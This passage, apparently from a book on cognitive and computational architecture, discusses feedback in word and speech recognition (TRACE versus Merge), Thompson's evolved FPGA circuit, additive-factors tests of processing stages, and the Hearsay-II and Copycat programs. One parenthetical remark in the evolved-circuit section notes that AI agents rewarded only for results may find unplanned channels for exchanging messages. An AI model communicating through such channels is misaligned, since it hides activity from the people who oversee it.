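Psychologists have tried to settle the matter by looking for cases in which knowledge or context alters perception. Jeanine Stefanucci and Michael Geuss, for example, reported in 2009 that people's estimates of an object's size can depend on how far apart their hands are. But the distance between the hands may change how large the object looks, or it may change only what people say about its size.

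### How much a missing arrow matters

Suppose A is the activity of a part that handles sensory input, and B is the activity of a part further along, such as a memory for words. A receives an input u from the senses, plus B's activity multiplied by e, the strength of the return arrow. B's activity is g times A's:

A = u + eB

B = gA

Putting the second equation into the first gives A = u + egA, and therefore

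A = u / (1 − eg)

as long as eg is below 1. (At 1 or above, the activity would grow without limit.) Someone who draws the diagram without the return arrow has in effect set e to zero, and will predict that A equals u. The table shows how wrong this is when u = 1 and g = 0.8.

| e | eg | A in the real system | A predicted without the return arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.09 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.67 | 1 |
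| 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 |

The one-way diagram misses a share of A's activity exactly equal to eg, which is 8% in the top row and 80% in the bottom one. If B barely responds to A, g is small, so even a strong return arrow causes little error. An anatomist who finds a thick bundle of fibres running backwards from one brain area to another has learned something about e, but the error also depends on g.

How much the omission matters also depends on when A is measured. With e = 1, A starts at 1, rises to 1.8 after one trip round the loop and to 2.44 after two, and takes about 20 trips to come within 1% of its final value of 5. If the system has to respond after one trip, the omission matters much less than it would once A had settled.

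The example also shows why return arrows are hard to detect from outside. Someone who varied u and recorded only the final values would find that A is always five times u and B is always 0.8 times A. A one-way system with an amplifier in front of A gives the same readings. An experimenter can distinguish the two systems only by intervening on B or measuring A before it settles. When u is 1, silencing B lowers A from 5 to 1 in the system with the loop but leaves it at 5 in the system with the amplifier.

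### Interactive activation

Psychologists have tested a return arrow most thoroughly in word recognition. In 1969 Gerald Reicher flashed words, scrambled strings and single letters at people and then asked which of two letters had been in a given position. After WORK, the choice might be between K and D. Both letters complete a word, so knowing that the string was a word would not help people choose. They were still more accurate with words than with scrambled strings or even single letters.

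James McClelland and David Rumelhart explained this in 1981 with the interactive activation model. It has units for the strokes that make up letters, for letters in each of four positions, and for four-letter words. Suppose a smudge covers part of the last letter of WORK, so that the visible strokes fit K and R equally well. The model then works as follows:

1. Each visible stroke excites the letters that contain it and inhibits the letters that don't. W, O and R become active in the first three positions, and K and R are tied in the fourth.
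2. Each active letter excites the words that have it in that position and inhibits the others. WORK gets support from all four positions. WORD and WORM get support from only three, and no word is spelled WORR.
3. The words inhibit one another, so WORK, which started slightly ahead, suppresses its rivals.
4. WORK sends excitation back to its own letters, including K in the fourth position. K pulls ahead of R although the strokes favour neither.

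The steps overlap. The computer updates every unit a little at a time, and the words begin to influence the letters while the strokes are still doing so. A unit with activation a and a positive net input n changes at each tick by

n(M − a) − θ(a − r)

where M is the maximum activation, r is the unit's resting level and θ is the rate at which it falls back to rest. Because of the factor M − a, extra input has less effect on a unit that is already close to its maximum. Feedback from words therefore makes little difference to a clearly printed letter and more to a smudged one.

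The model also explains why people identify letters well in pronounceable non-words such as MAVE. It has no unit for MAVE, but its units for HAVE, GAVE, SAVE and MAKE all become partly active and together support the letters in MAVE.

However, none of this requires an arrow from words to letters, because a reader who has recognised WORK can infer that it ends in K. In 1994 Jonathan Grainger and Arthur Jacobs explained the advantage for words with a model that had no such arrow, in which readers could answer from either the letter units or the word units.

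### TRACE and Merge

McClelland and Jeffrey Elman extended interactive activation to speech in 1986 with a model called TRACE. Its three levels represent acoustic features, phonemes (the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another) and words. Because speech arrives over time, the model has a copy of every unit for each moment, and together the copies record what the listener has just heard. Units at the same level compete when they represent conflicting interpretations of the same stretch of sound, and word units send excitation back to the units for their phonemes.

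William Ganong reported in 1980 that when listeners hear a sound halfway between "g" and "k", they tend to call it "g" before "-ift" and "k" before "-iss", because "gift" and "kiss" are words. TRACE has a simple explanation, which is that the unit for "gift" raises the activation of the word's first phoneme.

Fodor could have accepted this, because he counted knowledge of words as part of the language module. An arrow from words to phonemes therefore stays within one of his boxes and does not bring in outside beliefs. Dennis Norris, James McQueen and Anne Cutler drew smaller boxes, holding that even the stage that identifies phonemes works without help from the store of words. In 2000 they presented a model called Merge to show that the evidence could be explained without such help.

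In Merge, phoneme units excite word units but receive no input from them. The model has a separate set of decision units, one for each phoneme that the listener may have to report. These units take input from both the phoneme and word units, and compete with one another. When the word unit for "gift" is active, it supports the decision unit for "g" but doesn't change the phoneme unit for "g". In both models, phoneme units pass on partial results before they have finished, which psychologists call cascaded processing, so the models differ only in whether word units send input back to phoneme units.

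The equations for the loop show how two such different diagrams can fit the same answers. In a simplified Merge, the phoneme level is P = u, the word level is W = gP and the decision level is D = P + hW, where h is the strength of the arrow from words to decisions. With u = 1, g = 0.8 and h = 5, D is 5, the same as A in the system with the strong return arrow. An experimenter who asks listeners what they heard gets the same answer from both systems, although the phoneme level is 5 in the one with the return arrow and 1 in Merge.

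Norris, McQueen and Cutler argued that TRACE could not account for all the data on decisions about phonemes, and that Merge correctly predicted when words would influence decisions about sounds in non-words. They also objected in principle to feedback from words to phonemes. They said that if processing at the word level already identifies the word that best fits the evidence from the phonemes, sending that result back adds no new evidence. And if expectations about words could overwrite phonemes, listeners would hear sounds that nobody had made.

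The objection about evidence is right for an ideal listener, but the phoneme units in TRACE are not ideal. In simulations from 2018, supporters of TRACE added noise to its input and ran it with and without feedback. Feedback made recognition faster and more accurate, and it helped most when the input was noisy. Norris and Cutler answered in 2021 that feedback cannot distinguish a signal from noise and so has to amplify both. TRACE's supporters reply that competition between units favours the signal. A set of phonemes that forms a word gets sustained support from that word and suppresses its competitors, whereas random noise seldom forms a word. This seems to explain well why feedback helps TRACE, but it does not show that people use feedback, because a different one-way model might cope with noise equally well.

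Both sides have also appealed to simplicity. Norris, McQueen and Cutler (2000), in *Feedback on feedback on feedback*, a reply to their critics, argued that Merge is the simpler model. Merge has no feedback arrows, but it needs decision units that TRACE does without, and it is hard to weigh extra boxes against extra arrows.

### A test that bypasses the listener's answer

Nobody can switch off a listener's store of words to see whether the phoneme level changes. In 1988 Elman and McClelland got around this by looking for an effect that depends on the phoneme level but not on the listener's decision about which phoneme they heard.

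They used the way neighbouring sounds affect each other in speech. The tongue makes "s" and "t" towards the front of the mouth, and "sh" and "k" further back. A speaker who goes from "s" to "k" may not get the tongue all the way back in time, so the "k" comes out a little like a "t". Listeners correct for this, so they tend to hear a sound halfway between "t" and "k" as "k" after "s", and as "t" after "sh". Researchers call this correction "compensation for coarticulation", and both sides of the dispute agree that it happens before word recognition.

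Elman and McClelland made a sound halfway between "s" and "sh" and put it at the end of both "Christma–" and "fooli–". The next word began with a sound between "t" and "k" and could be heard as "tapes" or "capes". If the word "Christmas" restores an "s" at the phoneme level, listeners should compensate as if they had heard an "s", and report "capes" more often. If "Christmas" affects only the decision about the ambiguous sound, it should not change which word they report next. Listeners reported "capes" 9 percentage points more often after "Christma–" than after "fooli–".

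Mark Pitt and McQueen proposed another explanation in 1998. In English, "s" is more common than "sh" after the last vowel of "Christmas", and "sh" is more common after the last vowel of "foolish". A phoneme level that had learned which sounds tend to follow which could restore the missing sound without help from words. Pitt and McQueen found the shift with non-words that had the same biases. They then used the words "juice" and "bush", whose vowels make neither ending more likely. Listeners still labelled the ambiguous sound to fit the word, but the word did not change how they heard the next sound. Merge predicts this pattern, in which the word affects the decision but not the phoneme level.

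Results since then have been mixed. In *Lexical effects on compensation for coarticulation* (2003), Magnuson, McMurray and colleagues used words in which the sequence of sounds favoured one ending and the word itself favoured the other, and found a 6-point shift towards the word. McQueen, Alexandra Jesse and Norris failed to replicate this in 2009. They suggested that listeners in the original study had learned a bias during the experiment, because they heard clear versions of the real words but never of the non-word versions such as "Christmash".

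Luthra, Peraza-Santiago and colleagues (2021), in *Robust lexically-mediated compensation for coarticulation*, counted about 60% of the reported results as positive and warned that failures might have gone unpublished. They also noted that few experimenters had checked in advance that their recordings could show the effect. Recordings can show it only if the first word changes how listeners label the sound it is meant to restore, and a clear version of that sound changes how they hear the next word.

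They began with 35 context words and 32 pairs of target words, such as "sign" and "shine". In pilot studies, only 10 of the context words influenced how listeners labelled their final sound. When clear versions of these 10 came before the best of the targets, only 20 of the 130 combinations produced reliable compensation. The final experiment used four context words, "isolate", "maniac", "pocketful" and "questionnaire", and five pairs of targets that began with "s" or "sh". Every context word ended in an ambiguous sound, which removed the bias that McQueen and his colleagues had suspected.

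Each of the 40 listeners made 600 judgements. They answered "s" 45% of the time after "maniac" and "questionnaire", whose final consonants are normally made further back in the mouth, and 38% of the time after "isolate" and "pocketful". In a second group of 40, the figures were 45% and 39%. The team had registered its plan before the first experiment.

The experiment had a reassuring number of listeners but used only four words. Two imply a back consonant and two imply a front one, so any other difference between these pairs could have caused the shift. The statistical analysis allowed for variation among listeners but not among words, and the replication used the same recordings. Elman and McClelland had put the same sound after both of their word beginnings. In this experiment, each word had its own blend, and if the end of "maniac" was slightly closer to a real "k" than the end of "isolate"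 was, listeners would compensate for the sound itself.

*Lexically mediated compensation for coarticulation still as elusive as a white christmash* (McQueen, Jesse and Mitterer, 2023) reported data supporting an acoustic confound of this kind. *Do They Know It's Christmash?* (Luthra, Crinnion and colleagues, 2024) answered this and four other criticisms, and concluded that feedback is the most parsimonious explanation of the data as a whole. One way to check for the confound is to cut off the beginnings of the context words. If "-ate" and "-ac" still shift the next word by 7 points, the shift does not depend on the context words.

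The explanation based on sound sequences has become less plausible. Luthra and colleagues checked the context items from every such experiment they knew of, and found that the probability of the final pair of sounds correctly predicted fewer than half of the 26 positive cases, though it did predict three of their own four words. Longer sequences might predict more of them, but someone would have to specify which sequences.

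Failures to find the effect are hard to interpret because researchers still disagree about why listeners compensate. *Compensation for coarticulation despite a midway speaker change* (Viswanathan, Rinzler and Kelty-Stephen, 2024) discusses one account, in which the frequencies in one sound change how listeners perceive the frequencies in the next through contrast. An ambiguous sound has the same frequencies whichever word it ends, so if contrast fully explains compensation, a word could restore a phoneme without affecting how listeners hear the next sound.

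Other experiments also try to test the phoneme level indirectly. People who hear a clear "d" many times become less likely to report "d" afterwards. Arthur Samuel showed in 1997 that this also happens when noise replaces the "d" in "armadillo" and listeners only think they hear it. Norris and his colleagues suggested that words might retune the phoneme level gradually, over many trials, without affecting how the listener hears the current sound. Their suggestion, much like Fodor's answer to Churchland, keeps the one-way diagram for a single word but adds a slow return arrow that a diagram of learning would have to include.

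Recordings of brain activity don't depend on the listener's answer. In a 2020 study by Colin Noe and Simon Fischer-Baum, listeners heard sounds between "d" and "t" in blocks where only one of the two consonants made a word, such as "date" but not "tate". About a tenth of a second after an ambiguous sound began, the brain's response was closer to its response to the consonant that made a word. TRACE could reproduce this, but the one-way models tested in the study could not. However, the ambiguous sound came first in the word, so listeners had heard little or nothing of "-ate" by then. The influence probably came from an expectation they had built up over the block. This still looks like an effect of words on early hearing, but it is different from a word restoring one of its own sounds.

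Measuring which brain areas influence which others may also help. *New Levels of Language Processing Complexity and Organization Revealed by Granger Causation* describes tests of whether past activity in one area improves predictions of later activity in another. But if a third area drives both with different delays, one can seem to influence the other even when it doesn't.

TRACE and Merge therefore make different predictions only for measurements that reflect the phoneme level without being affected by the listener's decision. Both diagrams can account for how listeners label sounds, which is where most of the evidence lies. The compensation experiments favour TRACE slightly, since neither sequences nor bias alone explains all the positive results. A convincing result would need the same ambiguous recording in many different words.

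### A circuit with undrawn connections

Everyone in the dispute over speech is choosing between routes already drawn on a diagram. A system can also use a route that nobody thought to draw, even when its designer has a complete list of the wires. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that did this, produced in an experiment first reported in 1996.

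Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells and connections can be reset by software. He used a 10-by-10 corner of its 64-by-64 grid of cells. Each of the 100 cells could compute a simple logical function and exchange signals with its four neighbours, and 1,800 bits specified the whole arrangement. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He gave it no clock and no outside components, although a signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second and one cycle of even the faster tone lasts a ten-thousandth of a second.

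The design came from a genetic algorithm. A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, loaded each one into the real chip, played the chip ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the difference in average output voltage between the two tones. For each new generation, it kept the best string and produced 49 more by recombining and mutating the better ones. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson let the process continue to 5,000, and the whole run took two to three weeks.

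He then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every path of wires that led to the output, assuming that any input to a cell could affect its output, and this eliminated about half of the cells and wires. Next he looked for the largest set of cells that he could hold at a constant 0 or 1 without affecting the behaviour. A program fixed one cell at a time at random and released it if performance fell. This left 32 cells in the working part of the circuit.

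Some of the cells that Thompson could not fix had no path of wires to the output, so he had already eliminated them. Fixing one of these in the top left corner had a small effect, such as stray pulses or a short delay before the output changed. Fixing one in the bottom right corner badly damaged the circuit's performance, although no neighbouring cell used its result. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their immediate neighbours through the shared power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

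Engineers who later analysed the circuit found that all of these cells lay on or next to the path of a few signals whose timing was critical. When they varied the delays of those signals in a simulation, the output became unreliable in much the same way. They did not fully explain how the circuit measured the length of a pulse, and neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips could do the task.

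Ordinary chips have power supply wiring and electromagnetic fields too, but their designers take care that these don't matter. They divide a chip into parts, restrict how the parts may interact, and usually make signals wait for a clock, so that small disturbances die away before the next step. The arrows on an engineer's diagram are accurate because of this work. Thompson's algorithm rewarded only the voltage at the output, so a design that used an unplanned route scored as well as one that kept to the wires. (AI agents rewarded only for results may likewise find ways of exchanging messages that their designers did not plan.)

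Thompson also loaded the final designs into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The wiring diagram was the same, but the previously best design scored about 7% lower. Another design from the same population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and after 100 more generations the algorithm recovered perfect performance there. When he moved the new population back to the original corner, the design that had been best in the new region also did worse.

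## Whether processing runs in stages

The hospital robot's diagram implies that "perceive" finishes before "decide" begins. An engineer could check this by recording when each program starts and stops. Psychologists can rarely do that with a person, so they have tried to infer the order of mental operations from response times.

In 1868, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders made an early attempt to measure how long a mental operation takes. He timed people on two tasks, one of which seemed to need an extra operation, and subtracted the shorter time from the longer. This works only if adding an operation leaves the others unchanged. The American psychologist Saul Sternberg avoided the problem in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969) by keeping the task the same and slowing parts of it.

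### The additive-factors method

Suppose someone takes 500 ms to press the correct button for a digit on a screen. Dimming the digit adds 40 ms, and a harder rule for matching digits to buttons adds 60 ms. If the person first identifies the digit and then chooses the button, and dimming slows only the first stage while the harder rule slows only the second, the response should take 600 ms when both changes are made at once. If it takes 630 ms, the changes together add 30 ms more than the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that they act on a shared stage.

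If stage A's duration depends only on brightness and stage B's only on the rule, then

mean reaction time = T_A(brightness) + T_B(rule)

so dimming the digit costs the same 40 ms under either rule. Average times add in this way even if the two durations are correlated from trial to trial.

The prediction assumes that stage A ends before stage B starts and that the response follows when B ends. If the two ran side by side and the response waited for the slower one, the delays would partly overlap and the total would fall short of 600 ms. In *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method* (1978), Richard Schweickert used a project-scheduling technique to work out what to expect from mixtures of successive and simultaneous processes. The prediction also assumes that each change affects only one stage, so a dim digit may take longer to identify but must not leave stage B with a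 poorer result to work on. Finally, the changes must slow existing operations without adding or replacing any.

Experimenters also need precise data, because two factors have additive effects only if their interaction is zero. If the data are noisy, experimenters may fail to detect an interaction of 30 ms and report that the effects are additive.

Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, applied the method to a sleep experiment that Andries Sanders and two colleagues published in 1982. Sixteen people saw the digits 2 to 5 as patterns of dots and responded aloud. Sometimes extra dots degraded the digit, and sometimes the rule was unfamiliar, so that the right answer to "2" was "three". The participants did every version of the task both after a normal night's sleep and after a night awake in the laboratory.

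Sleep loss added 17 ms to the response when the digit was intact and 98 ms when it was degraded. But the unfamiliar rule added almost the same time whether or not people had slept, and whether the digit was intact or degraded. In both cases, the averages differed from exact additivity by only a few milliseconds. If there are two stages, sleep loss slows people in identifying the digit but not in choosing a response.

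People failed to respond on about 11% of trials, so the reaction times leave out some of the trials they found hardest. Sternberg found nearly the same pattern in how often people responded, apart from a slight interaction between the degraded digit and the unfamiliar rule that was probably not statistically significant.

### Changing one process without the other

Sternberg later proposed that two processes are modules if each can be changed without changing the other. He called this property separate modifiability, and its definition does not mention stages. One of his examples is an experiment Seth Roberts published in 1981 on how rats time intervals. A light or sound came on, and on some trials the first press of a lever after 20 seconds produced food. On other trials no food came, and the rats pressed faster and faster until about when food was due, then slowed down. Roberts measured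 when the pressing peaked and how fast it was at the peak, averaging over ten rats.

| Change | Effect on the time of the peak | Effect on the rate at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Food due after 40 seconds instead of 20 | 20 seconds later | 1.3 fewer presses a minute (standard error 2.5) |
| Food on 80% of trials instead of 20% | 1.1 seconds later (standard error 1.0) | 42 more presses a minute |

All four results matter. If nothing had been shown to change the rate of pressing, for example, the rate might have stayed the same when food came later simply because it was a poor measure. Together, the results support a clock that is separate from whatever sets the rate. The clock has to keep running while the rat presses, so these two modules are not successive stages. Roberts did not test the remaining combination, with food due after 40 seconds on only 20% of trials, so the experiment doesn't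 show whether the effects stay separate there.

The pattern resembles a double dissociation, but it comes from a single task performed by healthy animals, so interpreting it requires no assumptions about patients' brains before or after an injury. Finding two suitable changes is evidence for two modules, but researchers may fail to find them only because they haven't tried the right ones.

Sternberg's modules are processes, and one device may carry out several of them. In *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, Sternberg (2013) distinguishes a flow chart, whose boxes are operations in order of time, from a block diagram, whose boxes are the devices that carry them out. Suppose a reader forms a first impression of a smudged word and then uses it to re-examine the letters. A flow chart would show two boxes in a row, but the block diagram may have only one, with an arrow from its output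 back to its input. Stages are therefore compatible with feedback from words to letters, and evidence for stages is not evidence for separate parts of the brain or for one-way connections between them.

### The cascade model

In 1979, two years before the interactive activation model, McClelland published a model of cascaded processing, in which every process passes on partial results continuously. The activation of each process moves towards the level that its current input calls for, at a speed proportional to the remaining gap. If the second process in a chain takes its input from the first,

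da₂/dt = k₂(a₁ − a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the two processes and k₂ is the rate of the second. The first process follows the same equation, with the stimulus as its input and a rate of k₁. The person responds when the activation of the last process reaches a criterion.

Suppose the stimulus has strength 1, so that both activations end up at 1. Solving the equations gives

a₂ = 1 − (k₁e^(−k₂t) − k₂e^(−k₁t)) / (k₁ − k₂)

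If the first process is much faster than the second, the term with e^(−k₁t) soon becomes negligible. Setting a₂ to a criterion of 0.9 and solving for t then gives, approximately,

t ≈ 1/k₁ + 2.3/k₂

Each process's rate appears in a separate term, as each stage's duration does in Sternberg's equation. Slowing one process therefore adds nearly the same delay whatever the rate of the other, even though the two overlap in time.

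To imitate the experiment with the dim digit, we set 1/k₁ to 50 ms, rising to 77 ms when the digit is dim, and 1/k₂ to 192 ms, rising to 219 ms under the harder rule. The last column of the table comes from the full solution, without the approximation.

| Condition | Separate stages | Example of a shared stage | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright digit, easy rule | 500 ms | 500 ms | 500 ms |
| Dim digit, easy rule | 540 ms | 540 ms | 539 ms |
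| Bright digit, hard rule | 560 ms | 560 ms | 561 ms |
| Dim digit, hard rule | 600 ms | 630 ms | 599 ms |

The cascade's reaction times differ from exact additivity by less than 2 ms, which few experiments could detect. Yet its processes overlap. In the first condition, 100 ms after the digit appears, the first process has reached 86% of its final activation and the second has already reached 24%. Reaction times that fit a stage diagram therefore do not show that processing runs in stages.

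McClelland also found that two factors tend to interact when they affect the rate of the same process, much as they do when they affect the same stage. An experimenter could therefore use the same pattern of additive and interacting effects under either model to decide which factors belong together.

### Tests on whole distributions

Stages and cascades may still differ in how reaction times vary from trial to trial. Roberts and Sternberg developed tests of this kind in 1993. They added to the stage model the assumption that the durations of the stages are statistically independent. If so, the variances of the reaction times should be additive as well as the averages.

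Their summation test uses the whole distribution of reaction times. One kind of sum adds a random reaction time from the condition with neither difficulty to one from the condition with both. The other adds a random time from the dim-digit condition to one from the hard-rule condition. If independent stages produced the times, each sum contains one easy and one slowed duration for each stage, so over many draws the two kinds of sum should have the same distribution.

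Roberts and Sternberg also tested a model with alternative pathways, in which each response comes from only one of two processes. If half the responses come from a process that a dim digit slows by 80 ms, dimming the digit raises the average response time by 40 ms. A hard rule that slows only the other process raises the average by the same amount whether the digit is dim or bright, so the effects on the average are exactly additive, but the effects on the variance are not.

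Five sets of data fit the model with independent stages, but not the alternative-pathways model or F. Gregory Ashby's version of the cascade model. This is better evidence for stages than additive averages alone, but it excludes only the versions that Roberts and Sternberg tested. Miller, van der Ham and Sanders (1995), in *Overlapping stage models and reaction time additivity*, examined a range of models with overlapping processes. Many produced nearly additive averages, and a few also produced nearly additive variances. However, Miller had found in 1993 that another family of overlapping models generally does not produce additive effects. Sternberg accepted that without assuming independence, there were few ways to distinguish stages from some competing models.

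### Recordings from the brain

Brain recordings can time an event between the stimulus and the response. Before someone moves a hand, the motor cortex on the opposite side of the brain becomes more active than the one on the same side, and electrodes on the scalp can detect the difference. The start of this difference indicates that the brain has begun preparing to move that hand.

In 1995, Fren Smulders and colleagues used the onset of this signal to divide reaction time into two parts. Fourteen people responded to digits with one hand or the other. Degrading the digit lengthened the time before the onset by 34 ms and the time after it by only 1 ms. Requiring three keystrokes instead of one added 4 ms before the onset and 21 ms after it. In total, degrading the digit added 35 ms to the reaction time and requiring more keystrokes added 25 ms, with an interaction of only 2 ms.

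These results are harder to reproduce with a cascade than additive times are. In the example above, slowing the first process delays the response by 39 ms, but delays the moment when the second process reaches a tenth of its final activation by only about 12 ms. If the brain signal starts at an early point like this, then in a cascade a degraded digit should delay the signal much less than the response. Smulders and colleagues found nearly equal delays, as one would expect if one stage ends before the next begins. A cascade in which the signal appears later could fit better. Sternberg himself thought the agreement surprisingly good, because estimating the onset from averages over many trials can introduce errors.

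The same signal can also show that two processes overlap. In a 1992 experiment by Allen Osman and colleagues, the position of a character on the screen told people which hand to use, and whether it was a letter or a digit told them whether to respond at all. Making letters and digits look more alike delayed the decision to respond by 43 ms but barely affected the choice of hand. Making people use the hand on the opposite side from the character delayed the choice of hand by 121 ms but the decision to respond by only 3 ms. If people had chosen the hand first and then decided whether to respond, the delay in the choice should have delayed the decision too. It raised reaction times by only 16 ms, probably because most of it passed while people were still deciding whether to respond. These processes are separately modifiable but run in parallel, so whether processing runs in stages can depend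 on the task.

Recordings from single neurons suggest that even successive stages may not occupy separate areas of the brain. In 2000, Isabelle Mouret and Thierry Hasbroucq had a monkey respond to vibrations with its thumb or fingers. A harder rule added about 33 ms, nearly all of it between the activity of neurons tied to the stimulus and neurons tied to the response. But 55% of the neurons tied to the stimulus were in the motor cortex, and 32% of those tied to the response were in the sensory cortex. A diagram with one box for each area would therefore have put many of the neurons in the wrong stage.

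In *The Discovery of Processing Stages*, Anderson, Zhang and colleagues (2016) estimated the number and durations of stages directly from electrical recordings made while people recognised pairs of items they had studied. They looked for a sequence of brief events that recurred across trials. This method is useful for counting stages if they exist, but a recurring sequence doesn't show that each process finishes before the next starts.

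### What additive times still support

Models that rival the stage model and produce additive times still contain distinct processes, each influenced by a different factor. Sternberg therefore argues that these models weaken the case for stages but not for separately modifiable processes.

Tom Stafford and Kevin Gurney challenged this in 2011 with simulations of the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink while ignoring the word it spells. They claimed that a single-process model could produce additive effects of colour strength and conflict between colour and word. Sternberg replied that their simulated times were not additive. A conflicting word should have slowed the model by the same amount at all five colour strengths, but it slowed it by 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 in the model's units of time. Stafford and Gurney were right that additive times do not imply stages,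 and Sternberg agrees, but this simulation does not show that a single process can produce additive times.

Additive times can also justify predictions about interventions. If the delays from poor light and a complicated decision rule added up in the hospital robot, an engineer could expect better lighting to save about the same time whether the rule was simple or complicated, but she could not conclude that the robot finishes perceiving before it starts deciding.

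## Programs whose parts run at the same time

Unlike a psychologist, a programmer can read the code and log every step to find out exactly what the parts are and how they connect. But a diagram of the program can still be a poor guide to what happens when it runs, because the order of the steps may depend on the results of earlier ones.

### Hearsay-II and its blackboard

Hearsay-II was a speech-recognition program that a team at Carnegie-Mellon University developed in the 1970s. It answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, using a vocabulary of 1,011 words. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) reports that it interpreted 90% of test sentences correctly.

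Thirteen separate programs, called knowledge sources, shared the work. One divided the sound into segments, another proposed words, and another applied the grammar. They never called one another. Each wrote its guesses to a shared database, the blackboard, which had levels for segments, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. A guess came with a start time, an end time and a rating out of 100. The system worked in a cycle:

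1. A scheduler gives every waiting job a priority and runs the job with the highest.
2. If that job changes the blackboard, a monitor program adds a checking job for each knowledge source that has registered an interest in changes of that kind.
3. When a checking job runs, it searches the blackboard for what its knowledge source needs. If it succeeds, it adds the knowledge source's main job to the queue.

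Jobs that work on long, highly rated guesses get higher priority. The computer runs one job at a time, so the parts don't run simultaneously. The program is still asynchronous, because the order in which the parts act isn't fixed in advance.

Erman and colleagues trace how the program processes the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which took 2.25 seconds to say. The first five steps look like an ordinary pipeline, turning the sound into segments, the segments into syllables and the syllables into 90 possible words. Four of the 90 are right ("are", "by", "and" and "Feldman"), but "any" and "Feigenbaum" are missing.

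At step 6 a knowledge source picks out four promising fragments: "are" at the start of the sentence (rated 97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75). The grammar allows 292 words after "are", and the sound rules out 277 of them. Of the remaining 15, "Reddy" has the highest rating, 85, while the correct word, "any", is rated 65. A program that always extended the sentence from the left with the best-rated word would wrongly choose "Reddy" here.

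The scheduler turns to the end of the sentence instead. The grammar allows 100 words before "and Feldman", and "Feigenbaum" fits the sound best, so the program extends the fragment backwards to "by Feigenbaum and Feldman". At step 25 a knowledge source puts "any" in front of it, finds that "any" is also the last word of "are any", and merges the two fragments into a complete sentence. The program works on competing phrases such as "are Reddy cited by" for another 11 steps before it stops.

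The program added "any" and "Feigenbaum" to the blackboard only because it had predicted them from a phrase. Phrases therefore influenced words, as in an interactive model, but they didn't influence the segments, which nothing changed after step 1. In TRACE, the speech model with feedback, the influence would also have reached the sounds.

The knowledge sources are separate parts in the software sense. After 1976 the team replaced the two that proposed syllables and words with a single program, which was faster and more accurate. But a small change to one part could reorganise the whole run. One knowledge source only set how many words to propose in each stretch of sound. Changing it to request words only at the start of the sentence made all later processing run from left to right.

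The best order also depended on how well the parts worked. Researchers on two rival systems found that starting from fragments in the middle of a sentence was worse than some ways of working from left to right. The Hearsay-II team found the opposite. Erman and colleagues attributed the difference to the rival systems starting from single words, which are less reliable than sequences of words. Starting from single words also worked badly in Hearsay-II.

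One of these rivals, HWIM, had a central controller that called the other parts directly, which made new parts harder to add. But the controller's designers knew exactly how each part behaved, so they could guarantee that the first complete sentence HWIM found would be the best it could find. Hearsay-II's scheduler was built without such knowledge of the parts, so the program needed a rule of thumb for when to stop.

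HARPY, also from Carnegie-Mellon, did the same task with the same grammar and made fewer errors. Its designers wrote the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for how words run together as separate files. A compiler then took 13 hours to merge these into one network of 15,000 nodes, in which every path was a way of saying a permitted sentence. A diagram with a box for each file would match how people edited HARPY, but the grammar and the pronunciations were no longer separate parts in the running program.

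### Copycat's three boxes

Hearsay-II partly inspired Copycat, a program that makes analogies between strings of letters. Douglas Hofstadter began the project in 1983, and his student Melanie Mitchell later joined him. In a typical problem, abc changes to abd, and the program has to change ijk in the same way. Nearly everyone answers ijl.

Hofstadter and Mitchell (1995), in *The Copycat Project*, describe three main components. The Workspace holds the letters of the problem and whatever the program has built on top of them, such as a link between neighbouring letters, a group, or a correspondence between two strings. The Slipnet is a network of about 60 permanent concepts, including "successor", "leftmost", "group" and "opposite". The Coderack holds small pieces of code, called codelets, that are waiting to run. (LIDA, a later architecture, also uses codelets.)

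Some codelets only assess a possible structure and, if it looks promising, add another codelet to the Coderack to follow it up. Others build or destroy structures. Each codelet has an urgency, which determines how likely the program is to run it next. If the Coderack holds 90 codelets of urgency 1 and one of urgency 10, the urgent one has a 10% chance of running next. Hearsay-II's scheduler would have run the urgent codelet at once, and if each urgent codelet had added another equally urgent one, the other 90 would never have run.

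Every concept in the Slipnet has an activation, which represents its relevance to the problem. The activation rises when a codelet finds an instance of the concept in the Workspace, and decays unless something renews it. Active concepts add codelets that look for more instances. They can also bring other concepts closer together. For example, "opposite" labels the links between left and right and between successor and predecessor, so when it is active, the program can more easily substitute one member of either pair for the other. Hofstadter and Mitchell call this substitution a slippage.

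The program also computes a temperature from the state of the Workspace. The temperature is high when the program has built little, and low when it has built strong structures that fit together. At high temperatures the program chooses almost at random between two options, even if one has twice the weight of the other. As the temperature falls, it chooses the heavier option more often. For instance, if the program raised the weights to the power 0.5 at a high temperature, odds of 2 to 1 would become 1.4 to 1. With a power of 3 at a low temperature, they would become 8 to 1.

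These mechanisms matter most when the obvious rule fails. If abc becomes abd, what does xyz become? The rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" doesn't work, because z has no successor, and Copycat's alphabet doesn't start again at a. In *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001), Mitchell lists answers that people give, including xyd, xyy and xy. Many people find wyz more satisfying once they see it, because xyz is at the end of the alphabet just as abc is at the beginning.

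To reach wyz, the program has to match the a of abc with the z of xyz. The two letters are at opposite ends of their strings and of the alphabet. Building this correspondence activates the concept "opposite", which makes it easier for "successor" to slip to "predecessor". Codelets that run afterwards are more likely to treat xyz as a descending sequence, read from right to left, in which x corresponds to c. The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor". The active concept has changed the structures that the program builds on the same letters.

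### A run with a late change of view

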